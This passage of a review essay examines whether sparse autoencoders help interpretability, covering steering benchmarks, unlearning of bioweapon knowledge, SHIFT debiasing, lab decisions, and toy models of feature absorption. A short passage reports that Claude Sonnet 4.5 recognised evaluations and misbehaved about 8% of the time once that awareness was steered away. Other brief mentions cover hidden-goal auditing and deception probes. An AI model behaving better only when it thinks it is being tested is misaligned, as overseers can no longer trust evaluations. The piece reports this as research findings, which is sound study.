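| Prompting | none; an instruction in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
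| Difference in means | labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | latent that best separates labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won the steering test easily, which matters to anyone who only wants to control a model. But this result is little evidence about superposition, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Comparing the other five methods is more informative. They all steer by adding a multiple of one direction to the activation. ReFT-r1 (rank-one representation fine-tuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses labelled examples to fit a direction that detects the concept and also makes suitable answers more likely. It scored more than three times as high as the SAE latents, so single directions at these layers can steer fairly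 well, but the latents whose descriptions matched the concepts were mostly poor choices of direction.

The 2B experiments applied autoencoders trained on the base model to the chat model, because nobody had released any for the chat version. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the result. The SAE steering scores were similar at both sizes (0.177 and 0.151 on the 2B model, 0.191 and 0.140 on the 9B model), and detection was better on the 2B model.

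The descriptions are a more likely cause. Wu and colleagues concede that the descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly accounts for the poor SAE scores. A wrong description also hurts only the SAE, because the supervised methods learn the described concept from examples written to fit it, even when the latent represents something else.

SAE-A tests this explanation by ignoring the descriptions and using 144 labelled examples per concept to find the latent with the highest AUC. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse. The gap between detection and steering is even wider for the linear probe, which has nearly the best detection in the table and the worst steering.

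Overlapping directions can produce such a split. Suppose a model represents feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (1, 1), so that h = f₁(1, 0) + f₂(1, 1). The direction (1, −1) detects feature 1 perfectly, because its dot product with h is f₁. But (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to the activation raises feature 1 by 2 and lowers feature 2 by 1. The part of a good detector that cancels interference from other features also changes those features when an experimenter steers with it.

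An autoencoder should avoid this problem because it detects with an encoder row and steers with a separate decoder column. This may explain why SAE latents steered better than the probe, but it doesn't explain why the latents chosen by SAE-A, which were excellent detectors, steered no better than latents chosen by description.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) report in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that most latents are tied to either the model's input or its output, and few to both. They use the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's direction by the model's final weight matrix, to list 20 tokens the latent would promote. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To compute the output score, they amplify the latent while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience,"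 and measure the probability of the likeliest token on the list, with a small adjustment for that token's rank.

One latent at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model fired on the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. In a random sample of latents from every layer, high input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

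The output score needs no labelled examples and only one run of the model per latent. Arad and colleagues used it to filter AxBench's 1,000 concept-latent pairs for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only those whose latent scored above a threshold.

| Steering score of SAE latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

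They describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement, which is true relative to the AxBench figures. But their unfiltered run had already improved on those figures, and at layer 31 this accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. They used different instructions and a different judge from AxBench. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer first. If one fluent answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and another does the reverse, AxBench scores both 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, so it is fairer to measure the filter's effect against the unfiltered run, where it improves the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

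This comparison is still uneven, because the filter drops concepts whose latents look unsuitable instead of finding better latents for them. If five concepts score 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, dropping two of the zeros raises the average from 0.4 to 0.67 without improving any score. Arad and colleagues don't report how many pairs survived the strictest filter, and the rival methods' scores, taken from AxBench, cover every concept. The experiment shows that the output score can predict which latents will steer well, but not that the dictionary has a good latent for most concepts.

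Two papers suggest that choosing latents by their effect on the output also has limits. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected latents that fired more often on a task than on neutral text and discarded those with almost no effect on the output. In the 9B model, 2.7% of the remaining latents at layer 20 could not be steered within the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36. A latent in a late layer may therefore affect the output and still be impractical to use. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores was consistently suboptimal. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's direction often steered about as well, which suggests that the dictionary had split one useful direction among several latents. If so, choosing only one of them would give a weaker result than the dictionary allows.

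### Matching latents to human labels

Jørgensen and Hansen wrote their paper as a direct reply to AxBench and claimed in its subtitle that sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" or "alcohol". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag, using a score that heavily penalised false alarms. They required at least 50 posts per tag and a minimum output score, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each forum.

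On Gemma-2-9B, latents chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, for several forums, but they were less effective than prompting. The method also worked at layer 17, which the team had excluded while tuning it. The team did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

The LoRA score comes from AxBench and was measured on AxBench's concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their own tags, which are probably easier targets, since prompting also scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's descriptions. They answer that easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because their latents nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, while randomly chosen latents with Neuronpedia descriptions scored well below it. Their selected latents also steered better than random ones when both used Neuronpedia descriptions, so the choice of latent matters as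 well as the wording of the label.

Another difference is that AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether the autoencoder can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen search a dictionary of 131,000 latents and many tags for the best-fitting pairs. Their result shows that some latents have the effect their label suggests, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that it isn't among the 50. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see its main value in research, where it can confirm that a label is correct.

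### How much of the loss selection explains

When a different latent from the same dictionary does better on the same test, the first latent's poor result is evidence against the way it was chosen. It is not evidence against the dictionary, which contained the better latent, and even less against superposition. In AxBench's concept detection results, the SAE scored 0.247 below difference in means. SAE-A, which chooses latents from the same dictionary differently, closed 0.222 of that gap, or about 90%. Most of the SAE's apparent failure to detect concepts therefore came from the descriptions used to choose its latents.

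The steering results support a weaker conclusion, that some latents steer well and averaging them with the many that don't understates how well the method can work. Filtering doesn't explain the loss on the concepts it removes. For those, the description may be wrong, the dictionary may lack a suitable latent, or the model may represent the concept in some other form. The earlier probing experiments on harmful intent also showed a loss that poor selection could not explain.

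Better selection of latents can also require the labels that sparse autoencoders were meant to make unnecessary. SAE-A needs 144 examples per concept, and the difference in means between positive and negative activations, computed from the same examples, does better at both detection and steering. Selection by labels therefore supports the recovery premise on this test but weakens the advantage premise. Jørgensen and Hansen also use supervision, in the form of tags, though this takes less work because one tagged collection can label many latents at once. They could have computed a difference in means from the same posts, and without that baseline it is hard to say what the dictionary added. Only the output score of Arad and colleagues avoids concept labels, and it gives the least information about which concept a latent represents.

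### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Unlearning requires more than steering, because the model must lose one body of knowledge and keep everything else. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from two small Gemma chat models. They used a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions and, to exclude lucky guesses, counted only those the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

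In one unlearning experiment, researchers looked for latents that fired often on hazardous biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia. Whenever one of these latents fired, they clamped it, replacing its value with a fixed negative number. Setting the value to zero didn't work. In one case study, a latent for evolution and natural selection fired on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. With the latent at around −20, it chose a wrong answer with equal confidence.

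If the model's knowledge had depended on that latent alone, setting it to zero should have been enough. A latent for the topic of a question does not necessarily encode the answer, and the same information may also be in other latents or in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The strong negative value seems to push the model away from the topic without erasing its knowledge, which Farrell and colleagues note remains in the weights.

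To separate a latent's role in detection from its role in steering, one control used the selected latents to determine when to intervene but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen latents. In Gemma-2-2B this made unlearning much less effective, so the specific directions mattered. In the older Gemma-2B it made no difference, which suggests that the latents were acting only as detectors and that any large disturbance would have worked.

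The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to distort its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. On Gemma-2-2B, clamping 10 to 50 latents could remove as much knowledge as RMU, but it did more damage to answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography, and less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Damage to unrelated answers is the more relevant measure for unlearning, so the result still favours RMU. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the method of intervention would have to improve. They selected latents only by when they fire, an approach that Arad and colleagues later found unreliable for steering, but this doesn't show how much a better selection rule would have helped with unlearning.

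### Removing gender from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), an intervention that succeeded without labels for the concept being removed. Marks and colleagues trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M to tell nurses' biographies from professors', using data in which one profession was all women and the other all men. On a test set where gender and profession were unrelated, the probe was only 63% accurate, because it had largely learned to detect gender.

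SHIFT finds the latents that most influence the probe's decisions. A person then looks at what each one responds to and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. Switching off 55 latents raised overall accuracy to 88.5%. The combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy reached 76%. Before the change, the lowest accuracy for any combination was at most 63%, because it can't exceed the average. After further training on the same biased data, overall accuracy reached 93%, matching a control probe trained on unbiased data.

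*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, examined where this success came from. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to an autoencoder placed directly after the embedding, which turns each token into a vector before any other computation. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when the other 45 were switched off. Most of the benefit for the worst group therefore came from latents that could do little more than recognise individual words.

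The post then reports a baseline with no autoencoder, in which pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biased biographies and a new probe was trained on the remaining text. At layer 1, this probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had placed their probe, it reached 86.5% overall, slightly below SHIFT even before SHIFT's extra training. Which method does better therefore depends on the layer, but deleting a few words is competitive with SHIFT.

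On this task the latents matched the right concept and a person could select them by reading, so the recovery, concept match and selection premises held well enough. The advantage premise is the doubtful one. Word deletion works only if the researcher already suspects gender and can list the words that reveal it, whereas SHIFT can reveal a pattern the researcher did not suspect. To show that this matters in practice, SHIFT would have to succeed on a task that deleting a list of words could not solve. The post suggests using it to improve a probe for deception, or to stop a reward model from favouring flattery over correct answers.

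## How researchers explained the failures and what laboratories did next

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had predicted that sparse probes would recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts better than dense probes, but its experiment showed the opposite. Smith and colleagues then re-examined their reasoning. They had assumed that "harmful intent" is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and the wording typical of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and that the autoencoder would give each concept one latent or a small cluster of latents. If both assumptions held, a sparse probe could find the relevant latents and ignore the rest.

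### DeepMind's four explanations

Two kinds of pattern can predict the training labels and still mislead a probe. Noise doesn't carry over even to new examples from the same source, while a spurious correlation carries over to those examples but not to data from other sources. Sparse and dense probes both classified new prompts from the original source almost perfectly, so noise was not the problem. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations than the dense probes did. Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons for this, and the table matches each to one of the six premises.

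| Explanation | Premise at fault | Would a better autoencoder help? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few basic concepts | Concept match | No |
| The latents do not capture the basic concepts cleanly | Recovery | Yes |
| Some of the necessary directions are missing from the dictionary | Recovery | Yes |
| The dictionary represents spurious patterns as well as it represents the true signal | Selection | Not by itself, but discarding the spurious latents might |

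The team guessed that several of these apply at once. Unclean latents and missing directions would mean that researchers had not yet learned to train autoencoders well enough, and the method could still be promising. The team thought the problem might be fundamental if harmful intent is not a simple function of a few concepts, because it is the sort of thing people want to detect. They also considered a milder possibility, that the label is vague and depends on the values of whoever assigned it. But a vague label should also have hurt the dense probe on prompts from other collections, where it was nearly perfect.

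To avoid spurious patterns, a person could read the latents and discard those that look irrelevant. The team had in effect done this by using latents to find such patterns and then removing them from the data. Both kinds of probe improved, but sparse probes still performed worse. The test was incomplete because it removed only the patterns that somebody noticed.

"Fundamental" here refers to usefulness, so an autoencoder that failed in this way could still describe the network correctly. The team's data also give some reason to favour the two explanations that attribute the failures to poor recovery, since even a dense probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations.

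Smith and colleagues did not blame superposition in any of their four explanations, and the word does not appear in their post. One aim of interpretability is to find the definite set of concepts that a model uses, but they wrote that it was unclear to them whether such "true concepts" even exist. If no such concepts exist, the superposition hypothesis also has a problem, because it compares the number of features with the number of dimensions, and there may be no definite number of features. The post doesn't draw this inference, and a network could use many overlapping directions even if there is no single correct list of them.

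### Whether the probing test was a test of autoencoders

Several researchers debated the post on X, and Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, copied the exchange into the post's comments. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, objected that the method's main attraction is unsupervised learning, which he called the only way to learn something new. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that researchers had originally hoped for more. They wanted autoencoders to reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally decompose activations completely. He still considered the first hope promising, and said the probing experiments had tested the other two.

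Marks disagreed. He would not expect sparse probes on an autoencoder's latents to generalise much better than dense probes, even if the autoencoder decomposed activations perfectly into concepts that people can understand, with nothing missing. Expecting that would also require assuming that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. This assumption about classifiers could be false even if the autoencoder were perfect.

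For example, if nearly all the harmful prompts in a training set mention weapons, a latent that perfectly detects mentions of weapons would separate them well from the harmless ones. A probe built on that latent would be sparse and easy to understand, but it would miss a request for help with a phishing email. The latent works as it should, but limiting a probe to a few concepts doesn't ensure that they are the right ones.

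Marks was therefore rejecting the premise of advantage, one of the six. He thought the results showed a limit of interpretability more generally, in a setting where he had seen little reason to expect it to help. He would accept as a fair test a probing experiment in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the probe may use. He and his colleagues did something similar with SHIFT when they removed a classifier's reliance on gender.

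In his reply to Marks, Nanda said the size of the gap between sparse and dense probes mattered. He would have been content with a small gap, but a large one suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. He allowed that this could be because harmful intent "isn't a true concept" or because the autoencoders were bad. The first would be a failure of concept match and the second a failure of recovery, and the gap is consistent with either. Nanda's case against autoencoders did not depend on which it was, because he was judging whether they are useful for tasks people care about, and either failure makes them less useful.

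He also said that this experiment was not the only reason he had changed his mind. Attempts at other tasks, including unlearning, had failed. Autoencoders had shown many faults, such as missing features and absorption, in which a general latent does not activate where a more specific one has taken over its contribution. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people hoped, good uses should not be so hard to find.

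The DeepMind probing study, AxBench and the main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues all used Gemma Scope autoencoders, so a defect in that collection could have lowered the scores in all three. Together they are therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Kantamneni and colleagues' replication on a Llama model, with different autoencoders, makes it less likely that such a defect is the whole explanation.

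Marks accepted much of Nanda's evidence but drew different conclusions from it. He thought that poor reconstruction and unclear latents count against autoencoders specifically. When a simple method from outside interpretability performs best on a task, he thought the result counts against interpretability as a whole, because the task needed less insight into the model than people had assumed. He counted linear probes among these outside methods when researchers use them only as classifiers and ignore the direction they find. One of his examples was an auditing game in which teams tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had given a model. Some teams had used autoencoders, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative. Arthur Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, wrote that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, and that autoencoders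 had still delivered too little for the effort put into them.

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested testing whether autoencoders help predict the model's behaviour, for example whether it will refuse a request when it has processed only part of the prompt. This would avoid the mismatch between human labels and the model's concepts. Gemma might have a consistent concept that matches the human label for harmful intent most of the time but not always. An autoencoder that recovered that concept would lose points on a human-labelled benchmark but should help predict what the model does. Predicting behaviour would therefore be a better test of recovery, though refusal may also depend on many features.

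In a similar exchange below Subhash and Josh's post, someone replying to a critic conceded that the probing results matter little to people who want autoencoders only for discovery. The same person said the results fit the idea that autoencoders faithfully capture the model's own concepts, but that these are not the concepts people want. Subhash and Josh limited their criticism to autoencoders "in their current form" and suggested training future ones directly for downstream performance or readability, even if they reconstruct activations slightly less well.

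### Autoencoders as a kind of clustering

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, the second author of the DeepMind post, replied to Marks that he saw sparse autoencoders as an ordinary unsupervised method, like clustering. He did not expect them to discover the "true representational directions" of a language model. Such methods give a quick first impression of unfamiliar data, but they often divide it in ways a person would not, with odd gaps and boundaries. Once the person has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably test it better.

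The comparison with clustering weakens the premise that autoencoders recover the network's own features. A clustering algorithm told to find ten groups will return ten groups even if the data contain three kinds of thing, or no distinct kinds. The groups can still be informative. On this view, a poor sparse probe is unsurprising and a latent that reveals an unexpected pattern is a normal success, but neither is strong evidence about how the network represents its features. Rajamanoharan also doubted whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that need less compute, including those that need no access to a model's activations.

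Marks replied that he had always treated autoencoders this way, as fancy clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms. He knew that many others had hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a complete and highly accurate account of what a model computes, and he thought they had good reason to change their minds. He still saw a use for approximate understanding where no available data can isolate the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model that outputs its own beliefs and a model that outputs its user's beliefs may give the same answers on every example a person can check, but someone who could recognise the two mechanisms inside the model might still be able to remove one. The success of simple word deletion on the gender task had made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cases, but he thought the argument for trying it still held. Another commenter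 doubted that such cases would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

### Objections to the foundations

Some critics thought the problems were more fundamental than training methods or the choice of tasks. The DeepMind post refers readers to a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, for further flaws in autoencoders. Nanda, Conmy and several researchers at Anthropic co-wrote the review, so its contributors include people who had helped to develop the method.

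Lee Sharkey, the review's first author, went further in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), based on a talk he gave at Google DeepMind. He used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework until unsolved anomalies accumulate and cause a crisis. Sharkey argued that mechanistic interpretability inherited its framework from neuroscience and has gone through two smaller "waves" within it. In the first, researchers studied individual neurons but ran into trouble because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In the second, which began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, they adopted sparse dictionaries as the solution. He thought this second wave had now entered its own crisis, with the DeepMind post as the final trigger.

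Mixed results on downstream tasks are only one of the anomalies he lists. Others include:

- Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to occupy several dimensions, and nobody knows in general where one ends and the next begins.
- The framework does not explain why features have the geometric arrangement they do.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while the latents of larger ones can be broken down further.
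- Latents split and absorb one another, which suggests that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise.

The second and third items challenge the format premise. The last two concern recovery, but better training might not fix them, because an autoencoder that minimised its loss perfectly could still divide features wrongly. The missing definition affects the superposition premise itself. Sharkey objects that the field has never properly defined what is supposed to overlap, though he does not deny that representations overlap and counts this among the ideas the field took from neuroscience.

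His tentative alternative is parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. In a simplified case, suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix that is the sum of two components, each of which reads one direction v and writes another direction u. The output is then

u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x).

If x is perpendicular to v₁, the first term is zero, so deleting the first component changes nothing for that input. Likewise, a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should be removable on inputs that don't require that fact. The method searches for components that add up to the network's weights, using as few as possible on each input and keeping each as simple as possible. Sharkey calls these components mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

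Requiring the components to add up to the original weights limits how far they can be split, whereas a dictionary can always add more latents. It also ensures that the components account for all of the network's weights. In a 2025 post, Sharkey wrote that the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to demonstrate these theoretical advantages. He later stressed in a comment on the post that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm or even a third wave. He and others at the company Goodfire have continued the work, including in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues.

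### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment". Smith and colleagues did not expect autoencoders or related methods to transform interpretability soon, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. However, they were not committing to give autoencoders up. They thought others should still work on them, and the team would continue to use them as one tool among several. It planned to turn to other subjects, such as comparing different versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It might return to autoencoder research if it saw a promising new direction or real progress on the known faults. The team advised researchers still working on autoencoders to put less effort into reconstruction error and more into finding out what limits the method.

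The team broadened this change in late 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving particular safety problems with the simplest method that works. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team regretted measuring its progress in 2024 by reconstruction error and sparsity, because it could not tell what a somewhat lower error meant for an autoencoder's usefulness. It had learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. It concluded that autoencoders are powerful for discovering the unexpected, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

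A case from Anthropic had influenced this thinking. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The DeepMind team would have expected autoencoders to supply a better direction for such an abstract concept, but the autoencoders did not.

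Google DeepMind says in this later statement that superposition makes complete reverse-engineering difficult. It also considers the topic likely to stay relevant as models change. The team had thus lowered its hopes for sparse autoencoders while still treating the theory of superposition as sound. It adds in a footnote that larger autoencoders capture new concepts from what smaller ones left unexplained, so interference from superposition cannot account for all of the error. This fits the earlier suggestion that the dictionaries were missing directions.

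The team released Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after Nanda presented the new approach in a talk on 1 December 2025. This much larger collection of autoencoders and related tools covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says that fundamental research on such tools remains a low priority and that it hopes others will find the collection useful. In the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attribute the release to a surge of work that uses autoencoders to study how models carry out complex behaviour.

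The release addresses some of the faults the team described in March. Every autoencoder trained on a base model has a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model, because this kind of fine-tuning had helped in the harmful intent experiment. Training also uses a version of the Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption, and a penalty on latents that fire very often. The usual sparsity penalty controls only L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. A dictionary of 1,000 latents that each fire on 5% of tokens has an L0 of 50, and so does one in which 50 latents fire on every token and 950 never fire. The sum of the squared firing frequencies distinguishes the two, since it is 2.5 for the first dictionary and 50 for the second.

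It is unclear whether that last change improves recovery. When the team first described a frequency penalty in its March post, a commenter objected that frequently firing latents might together represent a real feature with several dimensions. Breaking them up could make each latent easier to interpret but make the dictionary less faithful to what the model represents. The team agreed that this was plausible.

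### Anthropic's continued use of autoencoders

Anthropic continued to develop autoencoders and apply them to its own models. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 calls them "a valuable tool" for studying behaviour relevant to safety. Anthropic's researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying, look for important latents that were active, then use them to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arose. They had done this for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's capabilities and safety. Most of this is the kind of exploratory work for which DeepMind still recommends autoencoders.

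Anthropic acknowledges practical problems with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder produces a separate set of active latents for every token, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. If 50 latents are active per token, a 500-token reply yields 25,000 values to interpret. Fellows at Anthropic therefore trained an autoencoder on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation, which reduces the number of values to 50. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the most active latents of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

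In a wider comparison, a language model judged the averaged latents to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with a success rate of 74% against 95% for ordinary latents, which often contain specific words from the text. Both measures assess how well latents describe a transcript, so they don't show whether a classifier built on latents would beat a dense probe.

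Anthropic has also looked for ways around the difficulty of reading latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), it introduced a method that turns activations into text, explaining that the outputs of tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". Its *Circuits Updates* for the same month included work on using latents' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer a model.

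## Sparse autoencoders tested where the true features are known

Researchers can test directly whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features by training it on data whose features they know. They choose a set of directions, add them in random combinations to make artificial activations, and check whether the autoencoder's latents match those directions. If an autoencoder fails this test, its failures on a real model are weaker evidence of how that model represents information.

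### Absorption without superposition

Absorption, one of the faults that Nanda listed, follows from the way autoencoders are trained. Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, and each has strength 1 when active. The child is never active without the parent, just as "the word *short*" is never active without "starts with S". Both are active with probability p₁₁, and the parent is active alone with probability p₁₀.

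Give the autoencoder two latents. Latent 1 has the direction w₁, and latent 2 has the direction w₂ + d·w₁, where d runs from 0 (correct) to 1 (fully absorbed). When both features are active, the activation is w₁ + w₂. Latent 2 at value 1 supplies w₂ + d·w₁, so latent 1 needs a value of only 1 − d to complete the reconstruction, and the two values add up to 2 − d. When the parent is active alone, latent 1 has the value 1. The expected sparsity penalty, in units of λ, is therefore

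p₁₁(2 − d) + p₁₀.

With p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.2, the penalty falls from 0.40 at d = 0 to 0.30 at d = 1, where latent 1 is inactive whenever the child is present. Reconstruction is perfect for every d, because an encoder with rows w₁ − d·w₂ and w₂ and no offsets produces exactly the latent values needed. Training therefore favours d = 1 over the correct solution, d = 0.

Part of this reduction comes from the extra length of latent 2's direction, which lets a small value contribute a lot. Autoencoders usually have decoder columns of length 1, in which case latent 2 needs a value of √2 at full absorption. The penalty is then 0.34, still lower than 0.40. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty on size, but its training also favors absorption, because full absorption lets it represent the child with one active latent instead of two.

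The two directions are perpendicular, so this example contains no superposition. An autoencoder would have the same fault in a network with more dimensions than features, so finding absorption is not evidence for or against superposition.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the effect by training autoencoders on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the features were active independently, four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing on those inputs and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions. The latents for the other two features stayed correct. Independence protects against absorption because the child sometimes occurs without the parent. A child latent that included part of the parent's direction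 would then add that part wrongly, and latents cannot take negative values to subtract it.

Absorption can hurt a sparse probe without affecting a dense one. In the example above, the fully absorbed latent 1 doesn't fire on a third of the inputs that contain the parent, which lowers its AUC from 1 to 0.83. A dense probe along w₁ still classifies every input correctly, and so does a sparse probe that uses both latents. But if a parent has hundreds of children, a sparse probe may need hundreds of latents to detect it. This may be one reason SAE probes improved only gradually as Kantamneni and colleagues allowed them more latents.

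### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model by having it name the first letter of a word, a task where the labels are known with certainty. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples followed by a new word, recorded the activation at that word, and fitted a dense probe for each letter. They compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it. None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders matched the dense probes.

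One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" fired. Its direction overlapped with the S probe only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. Removing it no longer had a significant effect after the part of its direction that lay along the probe was deleted, so that part had carried the information about the first letter.

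The team defined the absorption rate as a share of the words that the dense probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all of the letter's usual latents are inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. The team thought the rate probably understated the problem, since it excludes cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents absorb its contribution together.

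This test is less certain than the artificial one because we know the labels but not how Gemma represents them. It might represent "starts with S" in several parts. Even so, the removal experiment showed that the probe's direction affects the model's answer, so the main latent missed something the model uses.

### Splitting, hedging and the wrong L0

If the parent never occurs without some child, p₁₀ is zero and the fully absorbed latent 1 never fires. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation marks, each of which is a comma, a full stop or some other mark. A large enough dictionary can have one latent for each kind and no latent for punctuation in general, a fault known as feature splitting. The general direction remains only as part of each specific latent. The paper cites a study in which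 only a third of the latents in a dictionary twice the size represented new concepts.

Splitting doesn't always require a hierarchy. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, observed "over-splitting" in autoencoders trained for a specific task and built a toy model of it. A simple calculation shows how spare latents can encourage it. Suppose that when one feature is active, the activation is a unit vector in a plane, spread evenly within 30 degrees of the feature's direction. A TopK autoencoder that keeps one latent per input has an average squared error of about 0.087 with a single latent along the true direction, and about 0.023 with two latents, 15 degrees to either side. L0 is 1 in both cases, so using two latents for the feature lowers the loss.

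Two further faults concern how researchers set up the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites work on feature hedging, which affects correlated features when the dictionary is too narrow, and work showing that an incorrect L0 produces incorrect latents. The parent and child can illustrate both faults.

Suppose the dictionary has only one latent, and we ignore the penalty and the offsets. If the latent points along w₁, it misses the child, and the expected squared error is 0.1. Turning it 22.5 degrees towards w₂ reduces the error to its minimum, about 0.059, but the latent then represents a mixture of the two features. If the frequency of each feature is fixed, the best direction turns further from w₁ the more often the features occur together.

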